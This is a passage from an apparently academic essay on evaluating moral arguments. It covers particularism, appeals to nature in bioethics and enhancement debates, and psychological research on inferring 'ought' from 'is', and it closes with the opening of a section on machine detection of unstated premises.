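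She has supplied more than a bare conditional. If the manager ought not to read out the mistakes, then "If the meeting is on a Tuesday, he ought not to read them out" is true in the same trivial way as the conditional about Depo-Provera, even though the meeting's being on a Tuesday does not count against reading them out. A claim about what counts against an act can therefore be false when the bare conditional is true, and a critic can dispute that claim without attributing a general principle to anyone.

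The colleague fails the generality requirement and cannot meet it without giving up her view. She may think that humiliation does not always count against an act, perhaps because a comedian has agreed to let his friends mock him on stage. Ross, a leading generalist, would do only a little better. He could supply the general premise that harming people counts against an act, but he had no general principle for deciding whether the harm outweighs everything else, so he too would fail a test that demanded one.

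Requiring a general principle can also favour the wrong argument. The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment the famous violinist* retells Thomson's story, in which a doctor argues that you must stay attached to a violinist. He reasons that all persons have a right to life, that violinists are persons, and that a person's right to life outweighs your right to decide what happens to your body. These premises are all general, yet many people reject his conclusion because of what they think about this one case. He also leaves out the premise Thomson disputes, that unplugging the violinist would violate the violinist's right to life. The completeness check would catch that omission, but a checker who looked only for general principles would miss it.

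### A wording both sides could accept

A test that does not take sides might read:

Someone making a moral argument should say which facts count for or against the act in this particular case, and why those facts are enough to settle what someone ought to do. They may state a general principle but don't have to. If they would judge a similar case differently, they should name a difference that matters.

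Generalists can meet this test by stating their principles, and they can challenge anyone else with further cases. Dancy could probably accept it too, since he says a particularist might require some reason for judging two similar cases differently. He notes that some people would require only that a relevant difference exist, even if the person judging doesn't know what it is. That weaker requirement may be reasonable for someone making up her own mind, but the mayor could use it to excuse any broken promise.

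Asking what difference between two cases justifies treating them differently can be effective even without a general principle. Thomson considers people who oppose abortion because the foetus has a right to life but make an exception for rape. They seem to need the premise that people conceived through rape have less of a right to life, or none. She remarks that this has "a rather unpleasant sound", and anyone who agrees has to give up the exception or find another reason for it.

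Generalists and particularists would still disagree about how far naming a difference commits the speaker. He says everyone would lose hours a day under the walking-pace speed limit. The resident might ask whether he would also reject a compulsory first-aid course that took a week and saved as many lives. A generalist will expect him to reject the course too or find a further difference, while a particularist will expect him only to consider whether lost time matters in the same way in that case.

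Stephen Darwall argues that moral obligations require principles that people can state publicly, because otherwise they cannot properly hold one another to account. Particularists answer that people can hold one another to account by discussing the reasons in each case. Darwall's argument seems stronger for the mandate than for the staff meeting. The city will apply its rule to thousands of people and fine those who refuse, so the people affected have good reason to ask what else it could require of them on the same grounds. The colleague is advising one manager about one meeting, and the manager can assess her objection without knowing what she thinks about comedians.

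## Appeals to what is natural in bioethics and technology

Suppose the resident opposes the vaccine mandate because vaccines are unnatural. She hasn't explained what she means by "unnatural" or why it counts against vaccination. People have made the same complaint about heart transplants, IVF, cloning and genetically modified crops. Some rely only on the premise that whatever is natural is good, which is false because smallpox is natural and harmful. Others mean that a technology is dangerous, or that it conflicts with something they value, and those arguments need more careful answers.

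### Mill's two senses of "nature"

The classic attack on appeals to nature is Mill's *On Nature*, published posthumously in 1874. Mill distinguished two main senses of "nature": everything that happens, together with its causes, and only what happens without deliberate human action. A steam engine is natural in the first sense, because it works by the ordinary expansion of steam, but not in the second.

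In the first sense, nobody can disobey the advice to "follow nature". Someone who swallows poison conforms to the laws of nature as fully as someone who eats dinner. A man crossing a narrow bridge with no parapet would do well to think about the laws of balance, but if he ignores them and falls, he is still obeying the law of gravitation. Mill thought people confused this empty advice with the sensible advice to study nature so that they know what their actions will cause. But studying nature only helps people get what they want, even when they want to poison someone.

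In the second sense, people could at least try to follow nature, but Mill thought the advice was absurd and immoral. It is absurd because people act to change what would otherwise have happened. Ploughing a field and wearing clothes would both break the rule. It is immoral because hurricanes, famines and plagues do to people, on a larger scale, what we hang or imprison criminals for doing. If happening in nature were a good enough reason for us to do something, we would have the same reason to kill and torture, so Mill concluded that it is not a good enough reason to do anything.

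He also considered whether "nature" might have a third sense, meaning what ought to be. He rejected this because people who tell us to follow nature think they are giving us information, and on this reading they would only be saying that we ought to do what we ought to do. Moore later used similar reasoning against definitions of "good".

Mill's argument refutes the view that nature is a complete guide to conduct, but it is weaker against the view that naturalness counts in favour of some things and not others. Dancy holds that a feature can matter in one case and not in another, so he could say that naturalness might count in favour of a way of giving birth but not in favour of cholera. But anyone who says this has to explain why the cases differ, and the explanation will often be something other than naturalness, such as safety.

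### What people mean by "natural"

Mill admitted that the word had other senses. Siipi's *Dimensions of Naturalness* (2008) sorts them into three main groups, according to whether a thing's naturalness depends on its history, its properties or its relation to something else. For example, vanillin made in a factory is the same molecule as vanillin from a vanilla pod, so it is natural in its properties but not in its history. Cow's milk is natural food for a calf but not, in the same sense, for a human baby. Naturalness can also be a matter of degree. *On (Un)naturalness* argues that nothing is completely unnatural, but we can still distinguish types of unnaturalness. In an earlier article, Siipi mentioned further senses, including familiarity and normal functioning.

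The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Ideas about naturalness in public and political debates* (2015) reports how people in Britain actually use these words. The Council's researchers collected newspaper and online articles from the previous five years, parliamentary debates from ten years, and publications by campaigning and scientific organisations from twenty. They sorted uses of "natural", "unnatural" and "nature" into four categories:

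- value-laden uses, such as "cloning is wrong because it is unnatural"
- value-neutral uses, such as "natural selection"
- borderline cases
- discussion uses, which question whether naturalness has anything to do with value

They also reviewed earlier research on public attitudes and held meetings with 25 experts and 13 members of the public.

Most uses of "natural" were neutral, while "unnatural" was usually value-laden or borderline. Scientific organisations almost never used any of the three words to express a value. The overall share of value-laden uses was low, but it probably understates how often people appeal to nature, since the researchers counted only three words. The Council notes that people use "pure", "fake" and "designer" in the same way, so a search for "unnatural" would miss a complaint about designer babies.

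The Council found five accounts of naturalness behind these uses. Sceptics see no strong link between naturalness and value. Others trust the wisdom of evolved processes, believe that living things have natural purposes, treat disgust as a guide, or think that some technologies violate an order created by God. Foot's theory of natural goodness is one of the accounts based on purpose. The Council concluded that "natural" and "unnatural" are often placeholders for values and worries that people find hard to express. It asked journalists, policymakers and other organisations not to use the words without conveying the values or beliefs behind them.

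MercatorNet's *Upsetting the balance of nature* calls the paper an attempt to "outlaw" the idea that repugnance can be wise. That is unfair, because the Council took no position on which account was correct and only asked people to explain themselves. But the Council assumed that people can do so, and one prominent critic of cloning thinks they sometimes can't.

### Repugnance and cloning

After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, the American bioethicist Leon Kass (1997), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, argued for a ban on cloning human beings. In a passage that Econlib (2009) quotes, he describes repugnance as "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". He gives the examples of incest between a father and daughter, even with consent, and eating human flesh. He thinks nobody can fully justify our horror at these acts, and that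 this does not make the horror suspect. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People find the idea of cloning human beings repugnant.
2. Repugnance of this kind expresses wisdom about what is wrong.
3. So cloning human beings is wrong.

Kass openly states the second step, the bridging premise. To argue for a ban, he also needs a premise about which wrongs the law should prevent.

The best objection is that repugnance has a poor record. Many white Americans once felt it towards interracial marriage, and the Nuffield Council found a 1988 British parliamentary debate in which homosexuality was described as an "unnatural perversion". Mill observed that people judge guilt by how strongly they feel antipathy, so mere differences of taste have aroused as much horror as the worst crimes. Kass concedes that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that used to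 revolt them. He therefore needs a criterion for telling wise repugnance from prejudice. But a criterion such as harm to the cloned child could probably support a ban on cloning without any appeal to repugnance.

Some judgements we can't explain still have value. The critic who quotes Kass for Econlib is an ethical intuitionist, and he too thinks moral theories should begin with simple concrete cases. But someone who witnesses a murder usually still thinks it was wrong after learning more about it, whereas disgust at a new technology often fades as people get used to it. Tony Blair made this point in 2002 about heart transplants, which critics had at first attacked as unnatural.

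Kass also argues from the difference between begetting a child and making one. Dolly, he writes, is "the work not of nature or nature's God but of man". The bridging premise is that people ought to beget their children, not make them. A critic can reply that embryologists also make embryos by IVF, which most people accept, and that identical twins are naturally occurring genetic copies. Kass therefore has to explain what is special about cloning. One answer is that somebody has chosen the child's whole genome in advance.

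### Gifts and unchosen beginnings

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher, objects to this kind of choice in *The Case against Perfection* (2007). He thinks parents should appreciate their children as gifts, and that parents who design their children are trying to master something they should accept. We can set out the argument like this:

> Parents who choose their children's traits by genetic engineering become less able to accept their children as they are. Parents ought to accept their children as they are. So parents ought not to choose their children's traits in this way.

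The philosopher Frances Kamm, whom the Nuffield Council on Bioethics quotes, answers that cancer cells and tornadoes are also parts of nature, and asks whether we should honour them too. This is a good objection to the claim that whatever nature gives us is sacred, but a weaker one to the argument above, which concerns parents' attitudes. Sandel supports curing disease, and even Kass says that some of nature's gifts should be "opposed like the plague".

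Sandel's first premise is more doubtful, because parents can accept a child and still try to improve her chances. Sandel agrees that good parents do both, and he also criticises those who drive their children too hard with tutors and sports coaches. This suggests that he objects to excessive ambition, however parents pursue it. If so, the unnaturalness of genetic engineering adds little to the case against it, and a mother who makes one modest genetic change might be less at fault than one who plans every hour of her son's week.

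Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), is more concerned with how the child will see herself. He thinks that people can regard themselves as the authors of their own lives, and as one another's equals, partly because nobody decided what they would be like at birth. His argument has this form:

1. A person whose parents chose her genes to suit their own plans cannot fully regard herself as the author of her life or as their equal.
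2. Nobody ought to put another person in that position unless they can safely assume that she would agree to it.
3. Parents can assume this about preventing a serious disease, but not about choosing talents.
4. So parents ought not to choose their children's talents genetically.

Habermas's second premise is the bridging one, and many people with no particular respect for nature would accept it. The best objection is to his first premise. Nobody chooses her own genes, and a girl whose parents selected hers for musical ability can still take up football. Habermas replies that children can argue with their parents about how they were raised, but cannot argue with a genetic choice. But children cannot undo their early upbringing either. They do not choose their first language, for example, and few people think this prevents them from directing their own lives.

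### Should medicine only restore?

Sandel and Habermas both allow treatment for disease, so they need to distinguish treatment from enhancement. They cannot do this by calling treatment natural. John Harris, another bioethicist whom the Nuffield Council quotes, points out that people naturally fall ill and die early, so doctors who refused to interfere with nature could treat very little.

The philosopher Christopher Boorse offered a more useful standard in the 1970s. In his view, an organ functions normally if it makes the contribution to survival and reproduction that is typical for people of the same age and sex, and disease is a failure to function normally. Boorse meant this account to be purely descriptive, so nothing follows from it about what doctors ought to do.

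Norman Daniels supplied a bridging premise in *Just Health Care* (1985), that a just society ought to protect fair equality of opportunity. He argued that disease reduces the range of life plans open to a person, so a just society ought to provide care that maintains or restores normal function. His argument gives a reason to treat disease first, but it does not show that enhancement is wrong. Showing that would need a further premise, perhaps that doctors should do nothing except protect normal function.

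A case from the debate over growth hormone challenges Daniels's view. Two boys will both grow to about 160 centimetres without treatment. One has a hormone deficiency caused by a brain tumour, while the other has short parents. On Boorse's definition only the first boy has a disease, but both will face the same disadvantages. If opportunity is what matters, it is hard to see why only one of them should receive the hormone. Daniels can answer that health services need a workable limit and that disease provides one. This is a sensible reason for a spending rule, but it doesn't show that treating the second boy would be wrong.

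Vaccines also pose a difficulty for the view that medicine should only restore health, because they give healthy people an immunity they did not have before. Daniels can support vaccines because they prevent disease, but he is then relying on the value of preventing disease rather than on the idea that healthy bodies should be left as they are.

### Genetically modified crops

Some people who call a technology unnatural mainly fear what it might do. Suppose a campaigner argues:

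> This maize contains a bacterial gene that could not have got there through crossing maize plants. So farmers ought not to grow it.

He could complete the argument with the premise that people ought not to move genes between unrelated species. But bacteria with a human gene have produced insulin for people with diabetes since the 1980s, and few people object. Genes also move between species without human help. Cultivated sweet potatoes contain genes that their ancestors acquired from soil bacteria.

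The campaigner may instead be relying on the premise that farmers ought not to release organisms whose effects on health and wildlife nobody can predict. He must then add that the effects of this maize are unpredictable, a claim biologists can investigate. They may reply that ordinary plant breeding is unpredictable too, and that breeders have long used radiation to cause random mutations. The campaigner would then have to show that the maize is riskier than crops he already accepts. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, European regulations require a similar comparison. Companies must show that the characteristics of a modified food do not differ from those of its conventional counterpart, allowing for natural variation.

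One way to find out which premise the campaigner holds is to ask whether he would drop his objection if long trials showed that the maize was safe. If he would, his objection was about risk. If not, he has some other value in mind and should say what it is.

### What evolution tells us about risk

Worries about altering human beings have a firmer basis, which Bostrom and Sandberg try to make precise in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008). For any proposed enhancement, they pose the "evolutionary optimality challenge": if it would do so much good, why have we not already evolved to have it?

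Suppose a drug seems to improve memory without any drawbacks. A better memory would presumably have helped our ancestors to survive and raise children, so if a mutation could have had the same effect, we would expect it to have spread. Since it has not, the drug may well have a drawback that nobody has noticed. This evidence is weaker for smaller advantages, and very weak for slight ones, because less useful mutations take longer to spread. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a mutation that increases fitness by 10 per cent can spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it in 92 generations, or about 2,300 years. One that increases fitness by 0.1 per cent takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years.

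Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of exception, in which an enhancement could be beneficial even though it did not evolve. The first is that circumstances have changed. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce. An intervention that increased mental energy by burning more calories might have been harmful then but could be safe now. Drugs that keep people awake are more suspect, because sleep has functions besides saving energy that scientists do not fully understand.

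The second exception is that natural selection favours whatever helps organisms to reproduce, which is not always what we value. A drug that made people more compassionate might have harmed our ancestors by making them spare enemies who later attacked them. We might welcome such mercy today, even if it did not benefit the person who showed it.

Finally, some improvements are beyond the reach of evolution. No animal could grow a titanium skeleton, however useful it might be. Other improvements would require passing through a harmful stage. The appendix can become fatally infected, but people with smaller ones seem to be at greater risk, so selection may prevent it from gradually shrinking away. A surgeon can remove it. Evolution can also be too slow. Many adults cannot digest milk because the ability spread only after dairy farming began, but they can now take pills containing the missing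 enzyme.

If none of these exceptions applies, Bostrom and Sandberg expect the enhancement to fail or do harm. If nobody knows why the trait evolved as it did, they recommend great caution, although clinical trials or long experience can outweigh this concern. An enhancement that meets the challenge may still be dangerous, but there is one less reason to suspect it.

The challenge only helps to predict what an enhancement will do. To decide whether anyone ought to use it, we also need premises about which effects are good and how much risk is acceptable. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), a later version of the argument, suggests that the feeling that enhancement is arrogant may come partly from prudence rather than ethics. That may be true of many people, but Sandel would object to designing children even if it were perfectly safe.

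In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), Allen Buchanan argues that people trust nature far too much. He rejects the comparison between evolution and a master engineer, because natural selection cannot plan ahead and does little to protect people past reproductive age. He also denies that the human body is so delicately balanced that any change is likely to ruin it. He thinks leaving the body as it is can be unsafe too, since new diseases and changes in climate can make an old adaptation useless. His moral argument is that human nature includes cruelty as well as kindness, so knowing that a trait is part of human nature is not enough to tell whether it is worth keeping.

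Bostrom and Sandberg would agree with much of this, since they use the comparison with an engineer partly to find where it fails. The remaining disagreement is that they start with some suspicion of any enhancement, while Buchanan would go straight to what biologists know about the particular one. His approach seems better when direct evidence is plentiful, but their suspicion is reasonable when evidence is scarce and a mistake could affect someone's whole life.

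### Choosing and editing embryos

By 2025, several American companies were selling polygenic screening to people undergoing IVF. For each embryo, the company adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate the future child's risk of conditions such as diabetes or schizophrenia. Noor Siddiqui, the founder of one such company, Orchid, promoted the service by saying that sex is "for fun" and "embryo screening is for babies". Taken as an argument, her slogan might mean:

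1. Parents who screen embryos can have a child with a lower risk of disease than if they conceived through sex.
2. Parents ought to conceive in whatever way gives their child the lowest risk of disease.
3. So parents ought to use IVF and screen their embryos.

The bridging premise is far too demanding because it would require fertile women to undergo hormone injections and surgery to collect their eggs, even for a small reduction in risk. Siddiqui may only have meant that screening is a sensible choice for parents who want it, which is much easier to defend.

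Opponents of "designer babies" have often called such choices unnatural. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics quotes a 2014 *Telegraph* article that reports critics describing them as "selfish and unnatural" and as treating babies "like puppies and handbags". If "unnatural" means risky, the objection is stronger against editing embryos than against screening them. Parents who screen are choosing among embryos they could have conceived without help, so screening creates no untested combinations of genes. Supporters of embryo testing sometimes make this point, which is itself an appeal to nature. It is a fair answer to one worry about safety, but it gives no reason to think that parents ought to choose among embryos.

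Editing is different because it could produce combinations that the parents could not have passed on. Peter Visscher, Christopher Gyngell and colleagues estimated in *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025) that changing a small number of variants could, in theory, greatly reduce the risk of several common diseases, including Alzheimer's. Bostrom and Sandberg note that APOE ε4, a well-known risk variant for Alzheimer's, also seems to reduce childhood diarrhoea and may protect children's mental development. Protection against diarrhoea matters less where water is clean, so this looks like a case of changed circumstances. But a benefit to the developing brain would matter just as much as before. Until researchers know whether that benefit is real, the variant's survival is a reason not to remove it from an embryo.

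Direct evidence can replace this kind of caution. In 2015 a Scottish bishop, John Keenan, objected that a technique for preventing inherited mitochondrial disease "distorts the natural process of fertility". The technique uses healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, from a donor's egg. Ten years later, doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born after its use. In each baby, faulty mitochondrial DNA was either undetectable or at a level unlikely to cause disease. Eight young children are not enough to rule out later problems, but these results are better evidence of the technique's safety than its unnaturalness is evidence of danger. They would not settle the bishop's objection if he thinks conception has a natural purpose that people ought to respect. To defend that view, he would have to say what the purpose is and why it matters more than sparing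 a child a fatal illness.

### When "unnatural" is a reason

Guido de Wert, also quoted by the Nuffield Council, sets two conditions for the argument that something is wrong because it is unnatural. Some sense of "unnatural" must clearly separate the acts in question from others, and that same sense must show what is objectionable about them. He doubts that any sense does both. In 1984, a British government committee similarly dismissed the claim that infertility treatment is contrary to nature, because it found the words too ambiguous.

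A critic who calls embryo screening "unnatural" commits a fallacy if she means that it is wrong just because it requires human intervention, since the same premise would condemn surgery and reading glasses. If she means that nobody has studied how screened children turn out, she is offering a kind of evidence, which better studies could confirm or overturn. If she means that parents should not choose children the way they choose consumer goods, "unnatural" stands for a moral premise that she ought to state.

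It can help to ask a critic who calls screening unnatural whether she would still object if it were safe, and whether she would mind if the same result happened by chance. Someone may object to parents choosing a tall son but be happy for them to have one by chance. In that case, she objects to the choice, and she can explain why without mentioning nature.

The resident who calls vaccines unnatural can answer the same questions. If she is worried about side effects, the speaker can show her the trial results. If she would object just as strongly to a compulsory herbal remedy, her concern is consent.

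## Why people infer what ought to be from what is

Hume complained that writers move from "is" to "ought" without readers noticing. Psychologists have since tried to explain why people make this move so easily. One theory is that people explain customs too hastily and then mistake them for something inevitable and right. Another is that people are reasoning about how to achieve a goal they have not mentioned. The difference matters for anyone checking an argument, because on the second theory the person has a normative premise and could state it.

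### Roses, pizza and orange juice

People who wonder why Americans drink orange juice at breakfast tend to think of a feature of the juice, such as its refreshing smell. As Cimpian and Salomon explain in *The inherence heuristic* (2014), the custom owes more to advertising. Early in the twentieth century, California's fruit growers had more oranges than they could sell, so they ran a huge campaign for "orange juice for breakfast". Similarly, in 1890 the *Ladies' Home Journal* told its readers to use blue for girls and pink for boys, though pink now seems a naturally feminine colour.

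Cimpian and Salomon think people use a mental shortcut, the inherence heuristic, to explain patterns such as drinking juice at breakfast. It favours explanations based on the inherent features of the things involved. Someone wondering about this pattern is already thinking about juice and breakfast, so facts about them come to mind first. She quickly turns these facts into a plausible explanation and stops looking. Old marketing campaigns rarely occur to her, even if she has heard of them.

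Tworek and Cimpian (2016), in *Why Do People Tend to Infer “Ought” From “Is”?*, argue that this shortcut also leads people to approve of whatever is typical. If people think roses suit Valentine's Day because they are beautiful, they find it hard to imagine giving anything else, and the custom starts to seem inevitable and right. It seems less so to people who learn that businesses needed a flower they could import in bulk in February. Tworek and Cimpian tested this idea in five studies with 629 children and adults.

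Tworek and Cimpian had 122 American adults read passages written like press releases about common habits, including one reporting that 94 per cent of Americans eat pizza. Participants rated whether each habit was good or should be so, and how far they agreed with explanations of other customs that appealed to the customs' inherent features. Those who agreed more with such explanations also tended to approve more of the habits, with a correlation of 0.30. The correlation persisted after the researchers adjusted for education, intelligence, political views and belief that the world is just.

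To rule out the possibility that some participants simply agreed with everything, a study of 112 adults compared typical behaviour, such as giving roses on Valentine's Day, with untypical behaviour, such as giving sweaters. A preference for inherent explanations predicted approval of the typical behaviour only. Tworek and Cimpian repeated this study with 168 people and got the same result, but they mention in a note that the pattern did not appear in another study, where the two kinds of behaviour differed less in how common they were. Among 80 children aged four to seven, the correlation between inherent explanation and approval was 0.45.

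Correlations don't show what causes what, so Tworek and Cimpian also tried to change people's explanations. They randomly assigned 267 adults to read one of two sets of statements. One set explained customs through history or marketing, such as the statement that books and money are rectangular only by historical accident. The other described similar customs without explaining them. People who read the explanations gave the pizza habit and the others an average rating of 5.45 out of 9, compared with 5.78 in the other group. The difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.27).

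In a similar experiment, 48 children heard inherent explanations for three familiar facts and historical explanations for three others. For instance, an experimenter might say that brides wear white because white is really bright, or because an important queen once did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the children's approval averaged 0.74 for facts with inherent explanations and 0.66 for facts with historical ones (d = 0.36).

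These experiments only modestly support the theory. Both groups of adults averaged close to the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant was nearly neutral about whether Americans should eat so much pizza. The historical statements also seem to make people trust their first thoughts less, which could have made them more cautious about every question. The experiment with children avoids this problem because each child heard both kinds of explanation, but "white is really bright" may sound to a child like a reason for choosing white. Tworek and Cimpian tried to account for this by asking how "fun" each fact was, though they asked only 22 of the children.

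The same difficulty applies to many inherent explanations. In one item for adults, the suggested explanation is that toothpaste contains mint because the tingling makes teeth feel extra clean. Someone who believes this has both an explanation of the custom and a good reason for it. If they conclude that toothpaste should taste of mint, they are assuming that it is good for teeth to feel clean, and they have not obviously made a mistake.

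Independent evidence is limited. Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023), in *Eleven years of student replication projects*, describe a Stanford course in which each graduate student repeats a published experiment. One student repeated the pizza study with 74 adults and found a correlation of 0.18, which was not statistically significant. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this attempt as successful in its entry for *Why Do People Tend to Infer "Ought" From "Is"?*, but the same entry quotes the verdict that it "partially replicated" the original. I think it is inconclusive, since its 95 per cent confidence interval, from −0.05 to 0.39, includes both zero and the original 0.30. Another student repeated the study of roses and sweaters with 103 adults and found the predicted difference. Neither student repeated the experiments on causation, which matter most for the theory. Raters judged only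 about half of the 176 replications that Boyce and colleagues analysed to be successful, so the experiments on causation need repeating too.

### Reasoning from a goal

Elqayam, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Deontic introduction*, propose that people often reach an "ought" by working out what would serve a goal. Evans and Elqayam (2018), in *How and why we reason from is to ought*, illustrate this with Tom, who is cooking an Italian dinner for his wedding anniversary. The dinner will taste better if he uses olive oil from the small town of Fontignani. They expect most people to agree that Tom ought to use it, and think people get there in four steps, mostly without noticing:

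1. Using the oil will make the dinner taste better.
2. A better-tasting dinner is good.
3. So using the oil is good.
4. So Tom should use it.

In five experiments, participants read short stories containing sentences such as "If Lisa buys the booklet, she will pass the exam." The outcome was good, bad or neither. Participants rated how strongly they could infer that the person must, should, may or should not take the action. They tended to infer that people should do what leads to a good outcome and should not do what leads to a bad one.

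The researchers also tested each step by adding facts that would interrupt it. If the oil is past its best, it may not improve the dinner. If Tom is allergic to it, using it is no longer good for him. If its producers harm the environment, there is a competing reason not to use it. Each kind of fact made people less willing to draw the conclusion. This is good evidence that people's conclusions about duty depend on whether the act would bring about something worth having, and do not follow from just any fact. We would expect this if people were relying on an unstated premise about what is good.

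Tom's case resembles Black's argument about Fischer's queen, where "should" may only mean that the move serves Fischer's aim. The environmental example suggests people mean more than this. Environmental harm does not spoil the taste of the dinner, so someone who changes her mind because of it seems to be judging what Tom should do all things considered, not just what his aim requires.

In *Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought* (2017), Elqayam, Wilkinson and colleagues applied the method to moral conflicts. In one story, an anthropologist called Ben works with a tribe whose religious beliefs restrict how much fruit and vegetables they eat. Many members have scurvy. Participants judged whether Ben must get them to eat more of these foods, and whether he must respect their beliefs. Interrupting facts weakened the conclusion about food but had no significant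 effect on the conclusion about respect. The researchers argue that people already have a rule about respecting beliefs, so they do not need to derive one from the consequences.

The dispute over the vaccine mandate may have the same structure. The speaker bases his view of what the city ought to do on the deaths the vaccine prevents, so he would presumably lose confidence in that view if the vaccine turned out not to work. The resident starts from a rule against compulsory treatment, and learning more about the vaccine's effects would not change that rule.

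Evans and Elqayam accept that such reasoning is not deductively valid, but they think people could hardly live without it. Someone who sees another person burn himself on a hot stove can immediately adopt the rule of not touching hot stoves, without getting burned herself. This defence is convincing when everyone shares the goal, as nearly everyone wants to avoid burns. It is weaker for the mandate, because the resident also wants to prevent deaths but denies that this goal justifies compulsion.

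### What is common, old or natural

People may also infer norms from how many others do something. In *So It Is, So It Shall Be* (2017), Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho told children about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who had different harmless habits, such as eating different berries. Children disapproved of a Hibble who ate the Glerks' kind of berry, although nobody had said that Hibbles were supposed to eat their own. Disapproval declined with age between four and thirteen. Younger children may think a group's habit makes deviation wrong. They may also assume that a group with a uniform habit has a rule about it, which is often true of the groups they know, such as school classes.

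Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall argue that adults treat the mere existence of something as evidence that it is good. In *The Existence Bias* (2009), written with Jennifer Pattershall, they found that people rated an existing arrangement more highly than an alternative, and found a shape more attractive when told it was more common. In later work they found that people think better of acupuncture when they believe it is older. The effect extends to serious moral questions. In a study by Crandall, Eidelman and two colleagues, Americans who were told that torturing captives was a long-standing US military practice supported it more than those who were told it was new.

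In *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018) report nine experiments on whether commonness changes moral judgement. They varied how often participants saw other people behave selfishly or altruistically. Participants judged both kinds of behaviour more moral and less deserving of punishment when they were common. The result for selfishness is more interesting because most people already think it is wrong to be selfish at others' expense. In an announcement from Karolinska Institutet (2017), Björn Lindström suggested that this effect could explain why moral attitudes change over time.

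The word "normal" may make the step from "is" to "ought" harder to see. In *Normality* (2017), Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe asked people for the average, ideal and normal amounts of various things, such as daily hours of television. The amount people called normal tended to fall between the average and the ideal. So someone who says a family's habits are not normal may be partly reporting how other families live and partly criticising this one. A checker who classifies "normal" as descriptive would miss the criticism, as she might with "coercive".

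In a 2004 article, Paul Rozin and colleagues examined Americans' preference for natural foods and medicines. Most people who preferred the natural version still preferred it when told to assume that the artificial one was just as healthy or effective. A majority kept their preference even when the two were chemically identical.

Some participants may not have believed that the products were equal, but for those who did, health cannot be the whole reason for their preference. Rozin and his colleagues inferred that the preference is partly moral or aesthetic. Meng Li and Gretchen Chapman likewise argued in *Why Do People Like Natural?* (2012) that people value naturalness both for its supposed benefits and for its own sake. Someone who values naturalness for its own sake has a bridging premise, although she may find that premise hard to defend.

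### Mistakes and unspoken premises

The tendencies that psychologists often call biases can be reasonable, because a common practice can be evidence of what works. A newcomer who sees every farmer in a valley planting in April has good reason to do the same. She can reasonably assume that the farmers have learned from bad harvests and that she ought to do what will give her a good one. Longevity can be evidence in the same way. Tworek and Cimpian mention Chief Justice John Roberts's dissent in the 2015 case that recognised a right to same-sex marriage, in which he noted that heterosexual marriage had existed "for millennia". He may have meant that whatever is typical is good, or he may have been making the argument, associated with Edmund Burke, that institutions that have lasted have probably proved their worth.

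This defence has limits. Slavery and child labour were also common for centuries, partly because the people they harmed had no power to end them. It also doesn't explain why people find a shape more attractive when they think it is common, since a shape's frequency is no evidence that it works well.

The experiments on inherent explanations do not settle whether people are making a mistake. Suppose someone believes that lasting customs usually serve people well. If she then learns that a custom began as an advertising campaign, its popularity becomes weaker evidence that it serves anyone, so she should approve of it less. Tworek and Cimpian predict the same change, but because she no longer sees the custom as inevitable.

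A better design would measure the possible premise separately and then undermine it. Researchers could first ask people, among many unrelated questions, how much they agree that lasting customs usually serve people well. A few weeks later, they could tell the same people that a village has held its market on Thursdays for 200 years, and ask whether it ought to keep doing so. They would also tell a random half that the market has stayed on Thursdays only because a landowner's will requires it. The custom is equally old in both versions, but the will gives people a reason to doubt that Thursday suits the village.

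If people rely on the premise about lasting customs, hearing about the will should make them less inclined to keep the market on Thursdays, especially those who had agreed with the premise. If they infer "good" directly from "old", the will should make little difference. Asking for their views in advance matters because people who have already given a verdict can easily invent a premise to support it.

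The experiments on Tom's olive oil come closest to this, since people respond when particular steps are undermined, but they do not measure what participants believed beforehand. The better design could show whether people's conclusions depended on the premise, though not that anyone had it consciously in mind.

### Raters who share the premise

If people fill in premises without noticing, human raters probably do so when they judge whether an argument is complete. A rater who believes that cities may compel treatment to save lives might supply that premise while reading the vaccine argument and see nothing missing. A rater who agrees with the resident would be more likely to notice the gap. This is an inference from the experiments, none of which asked people whether an argument was complete.

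Even experts may infer what ought to be from what is. Evans and Elqayam point out that psychologists of reasoning have used experimental results to decide how people ought to reason. Some defended a standard because most people's answers fitted it, while others preferred the answers of the most able participants. Both sides needed a further premise about whose answers should set the standard.

Researchers could test the inference by giving raters two arguments for the same conclusion. One might say that the city ought to adopt the mandate because it would prevent 400 deaths a year, and the other that it ought to do so because most residents want it. Some raters will think that only the first reason can justify compulsion, and others that only the second can. The arguments need the same conclusion because people may look harder for faults in an argument when they dislike its conclusion. If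 raters more often report a missing premise when they reject that premise, some of their disagreement reflects their moral views rather than carelessness.

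## Finding unstated and normative premises by machine

Human readers may supply a missing moral premise without noticing, so a program that reliably found the gap would be useful. Computer scientists have mostly studied four separate tasks, and a program can be good at one and bad at another. The dispute over the vaccine mandate gives an example of each:

| Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
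| Detecting a gap | "This mandate would prevent 400 deaths a year, so the city ought to adopt it." | A premise is missing. |
| Writing the premise | The same argument | "A city ought to compel vaccination when doing so would save hundreds of lives." |
| Choosing the premise | The same argument and two candidates: "Saving lives justifies compulsion" and "Saving lives does not justify compulsion" | The first candidate |
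| Classifying a statement | "Compulsory vaccination is unfair." | A value judgement |

Writing the premise is the hardest to score, because several different premises could complete the argument.

### Choosing between two premises

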